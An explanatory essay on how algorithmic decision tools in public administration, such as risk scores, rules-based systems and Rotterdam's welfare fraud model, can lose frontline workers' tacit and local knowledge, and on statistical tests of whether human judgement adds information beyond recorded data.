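# AI Planning Tools in Public Administration and the Loss of Tacit Local Knowledge

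## Local knowledge, frontline discretion and the tools governments use

AI planning tools are computer systems that government agencies use to decide how to treat a person's case or where to put a service, or to advise the officials who decide. Agencies use them to set hours of home care, select benefit claims for investigation, direct police patrols and identify fire stations that a city might close. "AI" is a loose term for these tools. Some use statistics to estimate patterns from past records, but many are fixed calculations that a programmer wrote from a law or policy.

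All of these tools work from recorded information. Frontline staff and the public often know things about a particular family, street or office that central records lack. Some of this local knowledge could be stated in a sentence if anyone asked, but some is tacit, meaning that a person can use it in a judgement but cannot fully write it down. When an agency hands a decision to a tool, the decision may no longer draw on either kind. Most of the ideas that help explain how this happens are much older than the tools.

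### Knowledge that stays with people

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that there are things "that we know but cannot tell". His stock example was the cyclist, who keeps her balance without knowing how she does it, or while believing a wrong theory of it. He explained that in any skilled act a person relies on many small details while attending to the whole they make up. A doctor, for example, relies on slight signs in a patient's appearance while attending to the illness. Because the doctor is aware of these signs only through what they contribute to her picture of the illness, she cannot list them all, and a textbook list of symptoms is useless to a student who has not practised at the bedside.

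One of Polanyi's examples, recognizing faces, comes close to office work. The British police of his day kept a slide file of 550 facial characteristics, such as sets of eyes, lips and chins. A witness who might recognize the suspect at a glance picked the closest match for each feature, and the police assembled a composite, which could serve only as one clue among others. An assessment form works in much the same way. A worker who has visited a family at home picks the closest option for each item, and the combined answers go into the computer.

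A central office can also lack facts that people are able to put into words, because those facts are scattered among many people and keep changing. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) drew attention to knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a machine standing partly idle, a surplus stock or a cargo ship about to sail half empty. He argued that statistics do not solve the planner's problem, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may determine the right decision in a particular case. He concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decisions that depend on such facts.

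Hayek added that the man on the spot also needs wider information, so that his decisions fit with everybody else's. In a market, prices provide this information. An agency that rations care hours has no such price, and a caseworker who knows one family well may not know whether another family across town needs the hours more.

### Legibility and metis

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott begins by asking how governments came to see their populations. He argues that officials make the world legible by simplifying and standardising it until a central office can count and administer it. Permanent surnames, uniform weights and land registers all served this end.

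Scott's model case is forestry in late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where the state chiefly wanted to know how much timber, and so how much revenue, a forest would yield. One forester, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, sent assistants through a sample plot with boxes of coloured nails, one colour for each of five sizes of tree. They tagged every tree with a nail, and he worked out the count from the nails left over. Foresters used measurements of this kind to build tables for estimating the yield of a whole forest. The measurements left out other uses of the forest, such as grazing, kindling and medicinal bark. Foresters then replanted the forests to suit the tables, with a single species, all of one age, in straight rows, and peasants lost the uses that had not been measured. The first crop of timber did very well, but according to an account that Scott quotes, production fell by 20 to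 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce.

Scott contrasts this with metis, an ancient Greek word for cunning, which he uses for the practical know-how that people gain by doing similar but never identical things many times. Formal schemes depend on metis more than their designers admit, which is why workers can nearly halt production by following every rule to the letter. Scott does not reject planning, and he counts legibility among the foundations of welfare provision. He also grants that people with practical knowledge often guard it as a monopoly.

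Scott's stories about metis include both knowledge that its holder cannot explain and knowledge that officials do not ask about, and these call for different remedies. He heard the first story second-hand, as a staple of medical training. A physician of about 1900 diagnosed early syphilis with great success but could not say how. Hospital administrators had two other doctors watch him examine patients for several weeks, until all three realised that he was responding to a slight tremor of the eye. The second story comes from Scott's own fieldwork in a Malaysian village, where red ants were ruining the fruit of a prized mango tree. An elderly neighbour, Mat Isa, let black ants lay their eggs in curled palm fronds and moved the fronds to the tree, where the black ants drove the red ones off. He explained the whole method when Scott asked. Scott remarks that most agricultural officers would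 not have thought to ask.

An agency can easily capture knowledge like Mat Isa's by adding a question to its form, or a free-text field where staff write in their own words. It also needs a way to get those observations to somebody who can change the tool or the policy, not just the single case. None of this would have helped the physician, who would have left the box empty. For knowledge like his, an agency can study the worker closely enough to find the cue, which is slow and may fail, or it can let the worker act on a judgement she cannot fully justify on paper. Public bodies are uncomfortable with the second option, with some reason, since they owe people an account of their decisions.

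The boundary between the two conditions can move. Polanyi accepted that close study makes some elements of a skill explicit, but he thought it could never do so for all of them. Hayek's facts are hard to place on either side of the boundary, because they are easy to state but out of date by the time an annual form collects them.

### Street-level bureaucracy

Frontline workers, such as caseworkers, assessors and patrol officers, deal directly with the people a decision affects, and they are usually the people in a public agency best placed to use local knowledge. Michael Lipsky argued in his 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy* that these workers make policy as well as carry it out. He wrote that their decisions, their routines and the devices they invent to cope with pressure "effectively become the public policies they carry out" (quoted in Bovens and Zouridis, *From Street-Level to System-Level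 Bureaucracies*, 2002). Discretion, the authority to choose between outcomes in a case, gives them this power.

Discretion exists partly because no legislator foresees every situation and partly because time and staff are limited. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) point out in *Automated Discretion* that no tax office can check every return in full, so officials have to choose which ones to examine closely. Some of what looks like local judgement is probably this kind of triage.

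Knowledge of a case can also be spread across several people. In *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021) studied Danish caseworkers who help unemployed people into work. These caseworkers depend on memos from earlier colleagues and reports from doctors. An earlier study they cite found that Danish family caseworkers turned to one another when they were stuck on a case. A tool that treats the decision as one worker's act can miss those conversations.

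### Four kinds of tool

The tools in use differ in what goes into them and what comes out.

| Kind of tool | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Records about a person, household or business | A number that ranks the case by the predicted chance of some outcome |
| Rules-based algorithm | Answers on a form, or records from other agencies | An entitlement, an amount, a fine or a flag for checking |
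| Place forecast | Past events, with their dates and locations | A map or list of places where more such events are likely |
| Simulation model | A description of a city or service, with assumptions about how people use it | Estimated effects of a change, such as travel times after a closure |

Developers estimate risk scores from past cases. Denmark's labour market agency, for example, has a tool that predicts which newly unemployed people risk staying out of work for a long time. A fact that nobody recorded in the past cases cannot affect the score in a new one. The predicted outcome is often a proxy, a recorded quantity used in place of the thing that matters, as foster placement may be used in place of harm to a child.

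A rules-based algorithm does not learn from data as it runs, so if it omits something, a legislator or designer left it out, on purpose or by oversight. Governments can use either rules or data analysis for the same task. The Dutch tax authority, for example, selected suspicious returns using rules its staff had defined in advance, and planned to replace those rules with data analysis.

Place forecasts have a different limitation, since they are based only on events that somebody reported or an officer wrote down. Simulation models are more often weak in their assumptions. For example, a resident may know that nobody walks the route the modeller assumed people would take.

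### Four positions for the worker

A worker's options for dealing with an omission depend on her position relative to the tool. Bovens and Zouridis describe how the Dutch student grants office went through every arrangement of worker and tool in about thirty years.

At first, officials decided each application themselves. They knew most of their students, sometimes rang to ask how they were getting on, and estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. In the mid-1960s computers began to store the files and print the letters. Each time the office automated a step, it had to standardise the one before, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decisions.

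In this position, the worker decides with advice from the tool. In principle this protects local knowledge well, because the worker can override the tool by replacing its result in a particular case, but in practice the Dutch officials pressed a button to accept the result. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research from 2000 by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found most errors where a system gave incomplete support and civil servants relied on it too much.

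A new law in 1986 laid down the assessment in detail, and form processors replaced the officials. They typed in what students had written, and the computer produced the decision. A worker who enters data for a binding result cannot override it, but she may keep some influence if she is the one who describes the client. Zouridis and colleagues note that staff in such systems could still shape the input to get the outcome they wanted.

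A few officials stayed on to handle complaints afterwards, but they saw an application only when a student lodged a formal objection. An official in this position may have real discretion but hears only from people who suspect a mistake and are willing to contest it. Bovens and Zouridis wanted to expand these opportunities for correction with hardship clauses, which let an agency respond to special circumstances or a plainly unjust result, and with customer panels to help refine the system. The panels give citizens, but not staff, a limited way to pass what they know up to the agency.

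From about 1996, the need for workers to type in data also began to disappear. Students increasingly entered their own data, the agency drew on income records from the tax authorities, and ordinary cases no longer involved a worker. Bovens and Zouridis describe this as a shift from street-level to screen-level to system-level bureaucracy. By the last stage, discretion has passed to the designers and legal staff who turn a statute into software and never meet an applicant. Zouridis and colleagues report that computers decided 77 percent of Dutch child benefit cases by 2014, and they put the share for income tax returns at about 90 percent.

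When an official no longer decides a case, facts the official would have considered can be ignored, as happened with Dutch speeding fines. A prosecutor could once reduce a fine if the driver established convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. Under a system that began in 1990, the law set a fixed fine regardless of circumstances, and that reduction was no longer possible. A missing sign is not tacit knowledge, since anyone could have written it down, but the new procedure did not take it into account.

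Automation of this sort goes furthest where the law has an if/then form and thousands of cases are similar, and it fits badly where the law lists interests for an official to weigh. In 2002, Bovens and Zouridis left open whether it would extend to teaching, nursing and policing. In 2020, Zouridis and colleagues wrote that algorithms determined where police forces sent their officers, though the officers still worked on the street.

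### The case for the tools

The old grants office shows how discretion can go wrong. Two students in the same situation could receive different grants. Officials gave women smaller grants than men on the ground that a girl could sew her own clothes, a prejudice they mistook for knowledge of how students lived. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. He had noticed a fact about the student that no form recorded, but he apparently acted on it without asking whose car it was.

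Zouridis and colleagues credit the automated agencies with faster decisions, less paperwork and more equal treatment, since the biases of individual officials no longer affect who gets a benefit. Groothuis and Svensson found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where software supported the whole decision. Even Hayek, who trusted the man on the spot in commerce, feared officials with wide discretion as a "self-willed and uncontrollable apparatus". A literature review, *Digital Discretion*, suggests that computerised decisions can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones.

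Removing the individual official from decisions does not remove every bias, because a designer's mistake or a prejudice in the old records then affects every case at once. A written rule does at least give people something definite to challenge. An administrative court rejected the way the designers of the student finance system had translated the law on travel expenses into code, and a ruling like that can correct the calculation for everybody. A rule is harder to challenge if nobody can locate it. Zouridis and colleagues found that years of additions to the Dutch child benefit and income tax systems had left the decision rules so entangled with the rest of the software that even IT experts could not isolate them.

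## How to test whether a worker knows something the model does not

Some of what officials take for local knowledge is prejudice or guesswork, such as when the head of the Dutch grants office judged a student by a car. An agency can test a worker's judgements by comparing them with what happened afterwards. Asking her is less reliable, because she may be sure of a mistaken hunch or unable to explain a correct one. The comparison works best for risk scores, which predict an outcome that can be checked later. It works less well for rules-based algorithms, because later events cannot show whether a person was entitled to something.

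### The formal question

Let Y be the outcome, for example 1 if a child comes to harm within a year and 0 if not. Let X be the recorded data, U the unrecorded information and D the worker's judgement. The best possible score from the recorded data is E[Y|X], the average outcome among cases with the same X. No algorithm using only those data can improve on it, because families with identical records must receive identical scores. The worker's judgement therefore adds information only if D still predicts Y among cases with the same X.

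*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) turns this condition into a statistical test. The null hypothesis is Y ⊥ D | X, which means that the worker's judgement adds no information about the outcome beyond what is in the recorded data. If the data contradict this hypothesis, the worker is probably drawing on U.

A worker can be less accurate than the tool and still have information it lacks, so comparing their accuracy is not enough. Alur and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is the sum of X, U and random noise. The algorithm uses only X but weights it exactly. The expert sees both X and U, but she registers only whether each is high or low, and she is inconsistent. The algorithm can predict far better than she does, yet her forecasts contain information about U that no algorithm could extract from X. An agency that compared only accuracy would replace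 her and lose that information.

### A worked example

Suppose a risk score puts a large group of families at 10 percent. Half of them have a protective relative, such as a grandmother who takes the children when things go badly, and their true risk is 4 percent. The other half have no such relative, and their true risk is 16 percent. The score is correct on average, but it cannot separate the two halves because the form has no question about relatives. A caseworker who knows the area can tell which half a family belongs to 70 percent of the time.

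If she sends visits to the families she believes have no such relative, 70 percent of the visits go to families with a 16 percent risk and 30 percent to families with a 4 percent risk. The average risk of the families visited is 0.7 × 16 + 0.3 × 4 = 12.4 percent.

| How the agency uses 1,000 visits | Visits to families where harm would otherwise occur |
|---|---|
| At random among families scored at 10 percent | 100 |
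| Worker chooses among families scored at 10 percent | 124 |
| Worker chooses among them and is never wrong | 160 |
| At random among families scored at 20 percent | 200 |

Among families scored at 10 percent, a worker who is wrong three times in ten still increases the number of useful visits by almost a quarter. But if her visits displace families scored at 20 percent, the agency loses 200 useful visits to gain 124. Even perfect knowledge of her own families would yield only 160. She cannot see this from her own cases, a limit Hayek recognised in the "man on the spot".

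Local knowledge can therefore help within a score band while overrides across bands do harm. An agency could use the score to decide which bands come first and let the worker choose within them. This rule has exceptions, because the families she chooses would justifiably go ahead of families scored at 12 percent, and she may also know something about a particular family in the 20 percent band that makes its real risk much lower.

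### Doctors and a bleeding score

Alur and colleagues tried their test on doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The doctors could consult the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a fixed points calculation based on nine items such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as a mistake if the patient died or returned to hospital within 30 days.

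The doctors did badly if judged on accuracy alone. They admitted 86 percent of patients, though only about 42 percent turned out to need it, and 55 percent of their decisions were correct. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct 60 percent of the time and caught 98 percent of the patients who needed admission, compared with the doctors' 99 percent. A cut-off of 7 would have raised accuracy to 79 percent, but would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who needed care. The doctors were plainly being cautious, which a simple accuracy figure penalises.

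The researchers paired patients who were identical on all nine items. They then made 1,000 imitation datasets by tossing a coin for each pair and, on heads, swapping the two decisions. If the doctors had no useful information beyond the nine items, the swaps should have made the decisions no worse on average. In a run with 1,000 pairs, only 44 pairs could affect the result, because in the rest the two patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. In 42 of those 44, the doctor had admitted the right patient. The real decisions were better than those in every imitation dataset.

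So the doctors knew something that wasn't in the score, although it made a visible difference in only a small share of pairs. The test does not show what they knew. They may have known whether the patient takes blood thinners, which the score omits and the health record may omit too. A hospital could easily add that question to its form. The doctors may instead have been responding to the patient's general look, which no new question would capture. The test result would be the same in either case.

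Exact matches become rare as the number of recorded items grows, so an agency with hundreds of variables would have to pair cases that are similar but not identical. Even with nine items, a training sample of 2,893 patients contained 669 distinct groups, most with a handful of people. A follow-up paper, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), instead used seven larger groups within which no simple decision tree could separate high-risk from low-risk patients. The doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes inside these groups. But adding those decisions to the statistical prediction reduced the mean squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome) only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could have been due to chance.

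A small gain in prediction can matter a good deal when an agency is choosing whom to visit. In the worked example, adding the caseworker's judgement to the score lowers the mean squared error by less than 1 percent, from 0.0900 to 0.0894, but her visits reach 24 percent more families in danger. Gains this small are also hard to detect. By a standard calculation, an agency would need outcomes for about 1,200 families in that one band to have an 80 percent chance of detecting her skill, which is more than most individual caseworkers could supply.

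Alur and colleagues also looked at policies that use doctors only for some groups of patients. One policy left decisions to doctors in a single group and automated the other 86 percent. Among patients who did not need admission, it cut the share admitted from 77 to 54 percent. But it admitted only 97.4 percent of those who did need it, below the 99 percent expected under clinical guidelines.

An expert can also beat an algorithm without any extra facts. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared radiologists with eight algorithms at spotting a collapsed lung on 500 X-rays. Overall, they performed about equally well. But on the 148 images where all eight algorithms reported a collapse, one radiologist correctly cleared 43 percent of the healthy patients, while missing 16 percent of the real cases. The radiologists had seen only the X-ray, so their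 advantage lay in how they read it. However, the "correct" answer was the majority view of five other radiologists, so some of the advantage may be a shared professional habit.

The same paper describes a task closer to filling in a form. Volunteers looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had solved it. The algorithms received 33 features taken from each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. The best algorithm was right 72 percent of the time and the best group of volunteers 67 percent, but the volunteers' guesses still helped predict which groups had succeeded among those the algorithm scored alike. The 33 features left out some useful information in the photographs, much as picking a chin from a slide file left out some of what Polanyi's witness knew.

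### When the agency sees only some outcomes

To run such a test, an agency needs to know what happened in every case, including those it left alone, and often it does not. A tax office finds errors in the returns it audits, and a child protection agency learns most about the homes it visits. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised it in 2017, but *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) reports that medical statisticians had long studied a similar problem, in which only patients whom a doctor sends for a definitive test get a confirmed diagnosis. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists child welfare, urban planning and policing among the affected fields.

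In the worked example, suppose the agency learns of harm only in the families the caseworker chooses to visit. Its records show harm in 12.4 percent of those families and no outcomes for the families she passed over, whose risk averages 7.6 percent. A developer who fits a new score to these records will put the whole band's risk at 12.4 percent instead of 10. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, a model built this way predicts the outcome for people whom a human already thought likely to have it, not for everyone. The caseworker's skill has made the score wrong, and nobody can test for that skill because she chose every family whose outcome is known.

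Statistical corrections do not easily solve this problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers a decision-maker, such as a judge, who sees more than the recorded data. The data then give only a range of answers for how an algorithm would compare with her. Analysts can get a single answer by assuming that, among cases with the same recorded data, her choices were unrelated to the outcome. But this means assuming she knows nothing useful beyond those data, which is the point in dispute. The emergency study largely avoided the problem because the hospitals could see which discharged patients came back, and because a different specialist usually decided on treatment.

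The result is also harder to interpret when the worker's decision changes the outcome, since D may then predict Y because her action helped or hurt. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) considers this problem for advisers at Georgia State University, who used an algorithm's alerts to find struggling students. In a case based on a real one, a student tells her adviser that a medical condition stops her walking far, and the adviser builds a timetable around nearby classrooms. The researchers count such an action as expert only if it helps the student, the adviser chooses it because of unrecorded information, and it helps more because of that information. They proved that records of students, actions and outcomes alone can never establish all three conditions.

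The researchers could still look for actions that predicted results among similar students. Five of the 20 types of action passed this test, and they made up about two-thirds of everything the advisers did. Three of the five were associated with worse results, which might mean the advice was harmful but more likely means advisers had spotted students in trouble. Another, recommending a timetable, was associated with staying enrolled, perhaps because students who ask about next term's classes already intend to come back. The advisers' written comments mention money problems and personal circumstances. Even so, two-thirds is best read as an upper limit for these five types, because the recorded data in the test came from the time of enrolment. An action based on last term's grades, which the university also had on file, could have passed.

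Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, shows why using such tests to rate staff could backfire. In his model, one party decides, another advises, and an observer sees only the result of the option chosen. If both parties want to look well informed and choose at the same time, a scoring system can identify the better informed one in the long run. But with two options, no such system can also guarantee more than half of the benefit that good decisions would bring, and tossing a coin achieves half. People trying to pass the test stop choosing what is best. The result applies only loosely to caseworkers, because his leading example is a government and its opposition, and a risk score has no reputation to protect. It is still a reason to use these tests to study a tool rather than to grade the people using it.

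### Broken legs and trustworthy intuition

The psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians with statistical formulas in a 1954 book, and the formulas generally did as well or better. In 1986 he wrote that no other controversy in social science had so many different studies "coming out so uniformly in the same direction", a remark that Alur and colleagues quote. Later reviews agreed. The studies show that a clinician who is free to replace the formula with her own judgement will usually make the predictions worse. But they mostly compared accuracy, so the clinicians may still have had something to add.

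Meehl also described the best-known exception. Suppose a formula gives a very high chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then somebody learns he has just broken his leg. The broken leg is not in the formula's data, is easy to verify, and nearly settles the outcome by itself, so it justifies an override across any number of bands.

A leg in plaster is a good reason for an override partly because hardly anyone mistakes a sound leg for a broken one. Few of the facts a caseworker picks up are that clear, and she can easily think she sees a rare one where it does not exist. Suppose that one family in a hundred in the 10 percent band has a hidden problem that raises its risk to 90 percent. A caseworker recognises it every time, but she also thinks she sees it in one in ten of the other families. The families she flags then have an average risk of about 17 percent, so the agency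 would still do better by visiting families scored at 20 percent.

In 2009 Daniel Kahneman, known for his research on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied how firefighters and other experts decide under pressure, published a joint paper on when to trust intuition. They came from opposing schools, one concentrating on flaws in human thinking and the other on what skilled people achieve, as Supporting Families' *Using algorithmic decision tools in children's social care* (2019) describes the division. They nevertheless agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition. The situation must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have learned those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Feeling confident does not show that either condition has been met.

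A caseworker who closes a referral may never hear of the family again, whereas an emergency doctor often learns within hours whether a patient was seriously ill. Selective labels therefore limit what the caseworker can learn, as well as what a developer can. The Supporting Families post describes a hypothetical London social worker, Molly, who twice overrides a low score. In one case she phones a mother and, after 20 years of working with families, suspects the onset of psychosis. In the other, a neighbour has reported shouting, and that morning Molly heard about a child who died after a similar report. Both decisions would be recorded as the same override, and Molly might feel equally sure each time.

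### Field tests of local knowledge

Development economists have run some of the best tests outside hospitals, because poor countries often have to choose between a formula and local people when they hand out aid. In *Targeting the Poor* (2012), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues worked with the Indonesian government on a cash payment of about $3, and randomly assigned 640 neighbourhoods to three methods of choosing recipients. The first group used a proxy means test, a statistical formula that predicts a household's consumption from its possessions and other visible facts. The formula used 49 indicators, according to J-PAL's *Effectively Targeting Anti-Poverty Programs in Indonesia*. In the second group, residents met and ranked everyone from richest to poorest. In the third, residents made a ranking, and the government then applied the formula to a shortlist drawn from it.

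The community's choices had an error rate three percentage points higher than the formula's, or about a tenth more errors, when judged by who lived on less than $2 a day. The community did at least as well as the formula at finding the very poorest. The researchers found no sign that local leaders had captured the process, and leaders' relatives were less likely to receive money. Residents discussed households in an order the researchers had randomised, and they chose more accurately than the formula early in the meetings but got worse as they tired.

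The residents were less accurate than the formula, but they had information it lacked. When Alatas and colleagues held all the formula's variables constant, villagers' rankings of their neighbours still predicted consumption, so the villagers passed the same kind of test as the emergency doctors. They were less accurate mainly because they defined poverty, the Y in this case, differently from the government. For example, they counted a widow's household as poorer than another with the same spending. Residents were also happier with the results of the villagers' rankings and made 60 percent fewer complaints than under the formula.

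The combined method also had an error rate three points higher than the formula alone. Local people drew up the shortlist and the formula chose from it. The worked example supports the opposite order, in which the formula sets the bands and local people choose within them, but the experiment did not include that version.

In Malawi, village chiefs decided who received subsidised food and farm supplies. Basurto, Dupas and Robinson (2020), in *Decentralization and efficiency of subsidy targeting*, used household survey data to examine their choices. The chiefs favoured relatives, but this had limited effects on how well the aid was targeted. They also gave farm supplies to households that would get more out of them, so the subsidy produced more than it would have under strict targeting of the poor. This happened mostly in villages where people shared more, so a poor family that missed the fertiliser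 might still eat some of the harvest. A government that checked only whether the recipients were poor would have counted choices based on the chiefs' knowledge as errors. But this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Indonesia, since it rests on observing the chiefs' choices and estimating what another rule would have done.

The Paraguayan study has the neatest design of the three. In 2014 the government gave GPS phones to public employees who travel around advising farmers, so that supervisors could track them. Before anyone received a phone, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2021), in *Information Technology and Government Decentralization*, asked supervisors which employees should have one, then assigned the phones at random whatever the answers. This removed the selective labels problem, because the researchers could measure the effect of a phone both on employees the supervisors had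 picked and on those they had not. The sample covered 182 employees and about 14,560 farmers, according to J-PAL's *Using GPS-enabled Cellphones to Monitor Agricultural Extension Agents in Paraguay*.

Among employees whom supervisors had picked, a phone raised the share of farmers visited in the past week by 15.4 percentage points. Among the others, the share fell by 3.6 points, which could have been chance. The supervisors evidently knew who would respond to being watched, and employees' sex, cognitive ability and personality explained little of whom the supervisors picked. Dal Bó and colleagues estimated that giving phones to three-quarters of employees would raise visits by 7.7 points if supervisors chose and by 4.8 points if the ministry chose at random. But if the ministry first ran an experiment to predict who would respond, it could gain 9 points by giving phones to 70 percent, without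 using the supervisors' knowledge.

### Giving advice to someone who knows more

None of these comparisons shows what a worker will do once she sees a score. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, separates research on how well a tool predicts, how it compares with judges, and how judges decide when they have its advice. Only the third kind shows an agency what to expect from a tool that advises workers. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a child protection trial of this kind, in which outcomes improved although workers did not simply follow the score.

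*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) studies a tool that draws a worker's attention to selected facts about a case. It proves that when the designer cannot tell what private information the worker has, the design that is best for a worker with none gives the best worst-case guarantee. The worst case is a worker who knows nothing extra, because more information never hurts a person who uses it properly. The proof assumes that workers draw the right conclusions both from what the tool highlights and from what it leaves out, an assumption that fits Meehl's clinicians poorly.

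Overrides also change which score is best. Alur and colleagues imagine one doctor who ignores a tool for patients with high blood pressure and another who ignores it for patients over 65. The first needs a tool that is accurate for patients without high blood pressure, while the second needs one that is accurate for younger patients, and the same tool may not be best for both. They show how to build a single score that serves both doctors nearly as well as possible, provided that the overrides follow fairly simple patterns in the recorded data. Age and blood pressure are in the records, but a caseworker who sets the score aside because a grandmother lives in the next street is following a pattern that the designer cannot see.

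## How caseworkers' observations become data

The tests described so far take the recorded data as given, but in welfare and child protection, caseworkers often produce those data. A caseworker notices something in a kitchen or an interview room and looks for the box on the form that fits it. The software stores her entry as a code, and a developer later decides which codes a model will use and in what form. An observation can be lost at any of these steps. Even if it is kept, its meaning can change because the agency uses it for a different purpose than the caseworker intended when she recorded it.

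### Rotterdam's comment field

The Dutch city of Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people, and every year it checks whether some of them are still entitled to them. From 2017 it chose many of the people to check using a risk score that the consulting firm Accenture had helped build. Lighthouse Reports (2023), a non-profit newsroom, worked with the magazine WIRED to obtain the model and its code. The city refused to release the training records and sent charts instead, but the file behind the charts contained the records, without names. The journalists could therefore trace what happened to a caseworker's remarks.

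*Re-examining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, says the Rotterdam model's data came from the system that administers benefits and from another source that held information on getting job seekers back to work. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), the Pulitzer Center's text of the joint investigation, counts 54 caseworker judgements among the model's 315 inputs and illustrates them with invented recipients. The caseworker of one, a single mother called Sara, notes that her "clothing, makeup, and/or hairstyle are unsuitable for job application". An adviser might use that remark to prepare Sara for an interview, but Rotterdam's model used remarks like it as evidence about whether the city was paying recipients money they were not owed.

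Caseworkers also had a field for general observations, which the developers reduced to a single digit.

| What the caseworker writes | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| "shows no desire to achieve results" | 1 |
| "shows desire to achieve results" | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 |

The two comments have opposite meanings, but the model could not distinguish them. If two people's other records matched, they received the same score whichever comment each had, just as families with and without a protective relative did in the earlier worked example. The caseworker's judgement was in the city's files, but it did not affect the score.

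The digit recorded whether a caseworker had written anything, which depends partly on her habits and on how the conversation went. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues found that people with poor Dutch were less likely to have comments in fields such as "attitude". For one migrant profile they tested, the missing comments slightly raised the risk score. Perhaps caseworkers found it harder to form an impression of someone they could barely talk to. If so, the score rose because the caseworker knew less about the client.

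The city recorded native language using number codes for 265 languages, but half the people in the data had the code 0, and the city's director of income told the journalists that nobody knew what that code meant. People with that code were over-represented among the high scores.

Caseworkers had little chance to notice any of this, because their manual did not mention that the scoring model used their notes or that it counted praise and criticism the same.

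### What the reconstruction showed

The model was a gradient boosting machine made of 500 decision trees. The program builds each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Each tree sorts a person by up to nine yes-or-no questions and assigns a value, and the model combines these values into a score between 0 and 1. Because the trees combine inputs, the same entry can raise one person's score and lower another's, so even a caseworker who knew about the model could not have predicted how her remark would affect a score.

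To test whether one characteristic alone changes a person's chance of being flagged as high-risk, Braun and colleagues made two copies of the training records. They gave everyone in one copy the characteristic and everyone in the other its opposite, left the rest of each record unchanged, and ran both copies through the model. With the language fields set to poor Dutch, the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people as with the same fields set to good Dutch.

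Caseworkers' judgements also affected the scores. For another invented recipient, an Arabic-speaking man called Yusef, a caseworker's doubt that he would find a job moved him up 3,290 places in a ranking of 30,000. That number is approximate because the journalists had to simulate the ranking from an average and a spread that the city supplied. Caseworkers often judged that people who had not passed the Dutch language requirement had poor job prospects, so the same difficulty could raise Yusef's score twice, first through the language fields and then through the caseworker's opinion.

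The city's evaluation found the model 50 percent better than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing", which seems harsher than that figure warrants. Random checks found some irregularity for about 21 percent of recipients. If the improvement held citywide, 1,000 investigations would find about 315 irregularities instead of 210.

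Many of those would have been honest mistakes. Rotterdam says that a lot of breaches happen because recipients must report small changes immediately, through a process that many of them do not understand. The training data gave the same label to people who had misunderstood a form and people who had hidden income. A caseworker who had dealt with the person could often have told the difference, so the developers had lost local knowledge from the outcome labels as well as from the inputs.

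The training cases were also a poor sample. They came partly from tips and from checks on whole groups, which is another instance of the selective labels problem. Only 52 of the 12,707 people were under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880, yet being young raised scores more than any other factor. The journalists never obtained the outcomes of the investigations, so they could not tell whether the groups with high scores broke the rules more often.

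### What the city did next

Rotterdam changed the model's list of inputs four times and suspended the model in 2021, after a critical outside review. It then looked for a better one and gave up. According to the Algorithm Register, the city could not rule out that inputs such as language skills were proxies for a person's origin. The English version of the entry states that the algorithm did not process age, although the city's internal evaluations ranked age as the most important input.

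Income consultants, the staff who interview recipients, had made the final decision on entitlement all along. In a later letter, the city government, Gemeente Rotterdam, said that the consultants help people fill in the department's forms during a re-examination, and that it now surveys recipients about the experience.

van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have found the model's biases before using it, by examining its categories. That is surely true of the comment field, because anyone who asked what a 1 stood for would have found the fault without needing a single outcome. Amsterdam took more care over the inputs when it built a fraud model of its own.

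Removing the model did not restore the conversations that caseworkers used to have. *The Digital Welfare State*, Kersing's 2026 dissertation on Rotterdam's welfare services, describes how an applicant's first contact has changed from a meeting to an online form, which the caseworker reads on a screen. Later contacts focus on checking information, filling gaps and correcting mistakes in the city's records. Caseworkers and clients still meet in person, but a caseworker who arrives with a list of gaps may have less time to notice things the form never covered. Clients also have little opportunity to correct what caseworkers write. Kersing quotes a recipient, Mrs Ceylan, who told a council committee in December 2021 that citizens should be able to see everything the city holds on them, including the notes.

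### A needs assessment that sets payments

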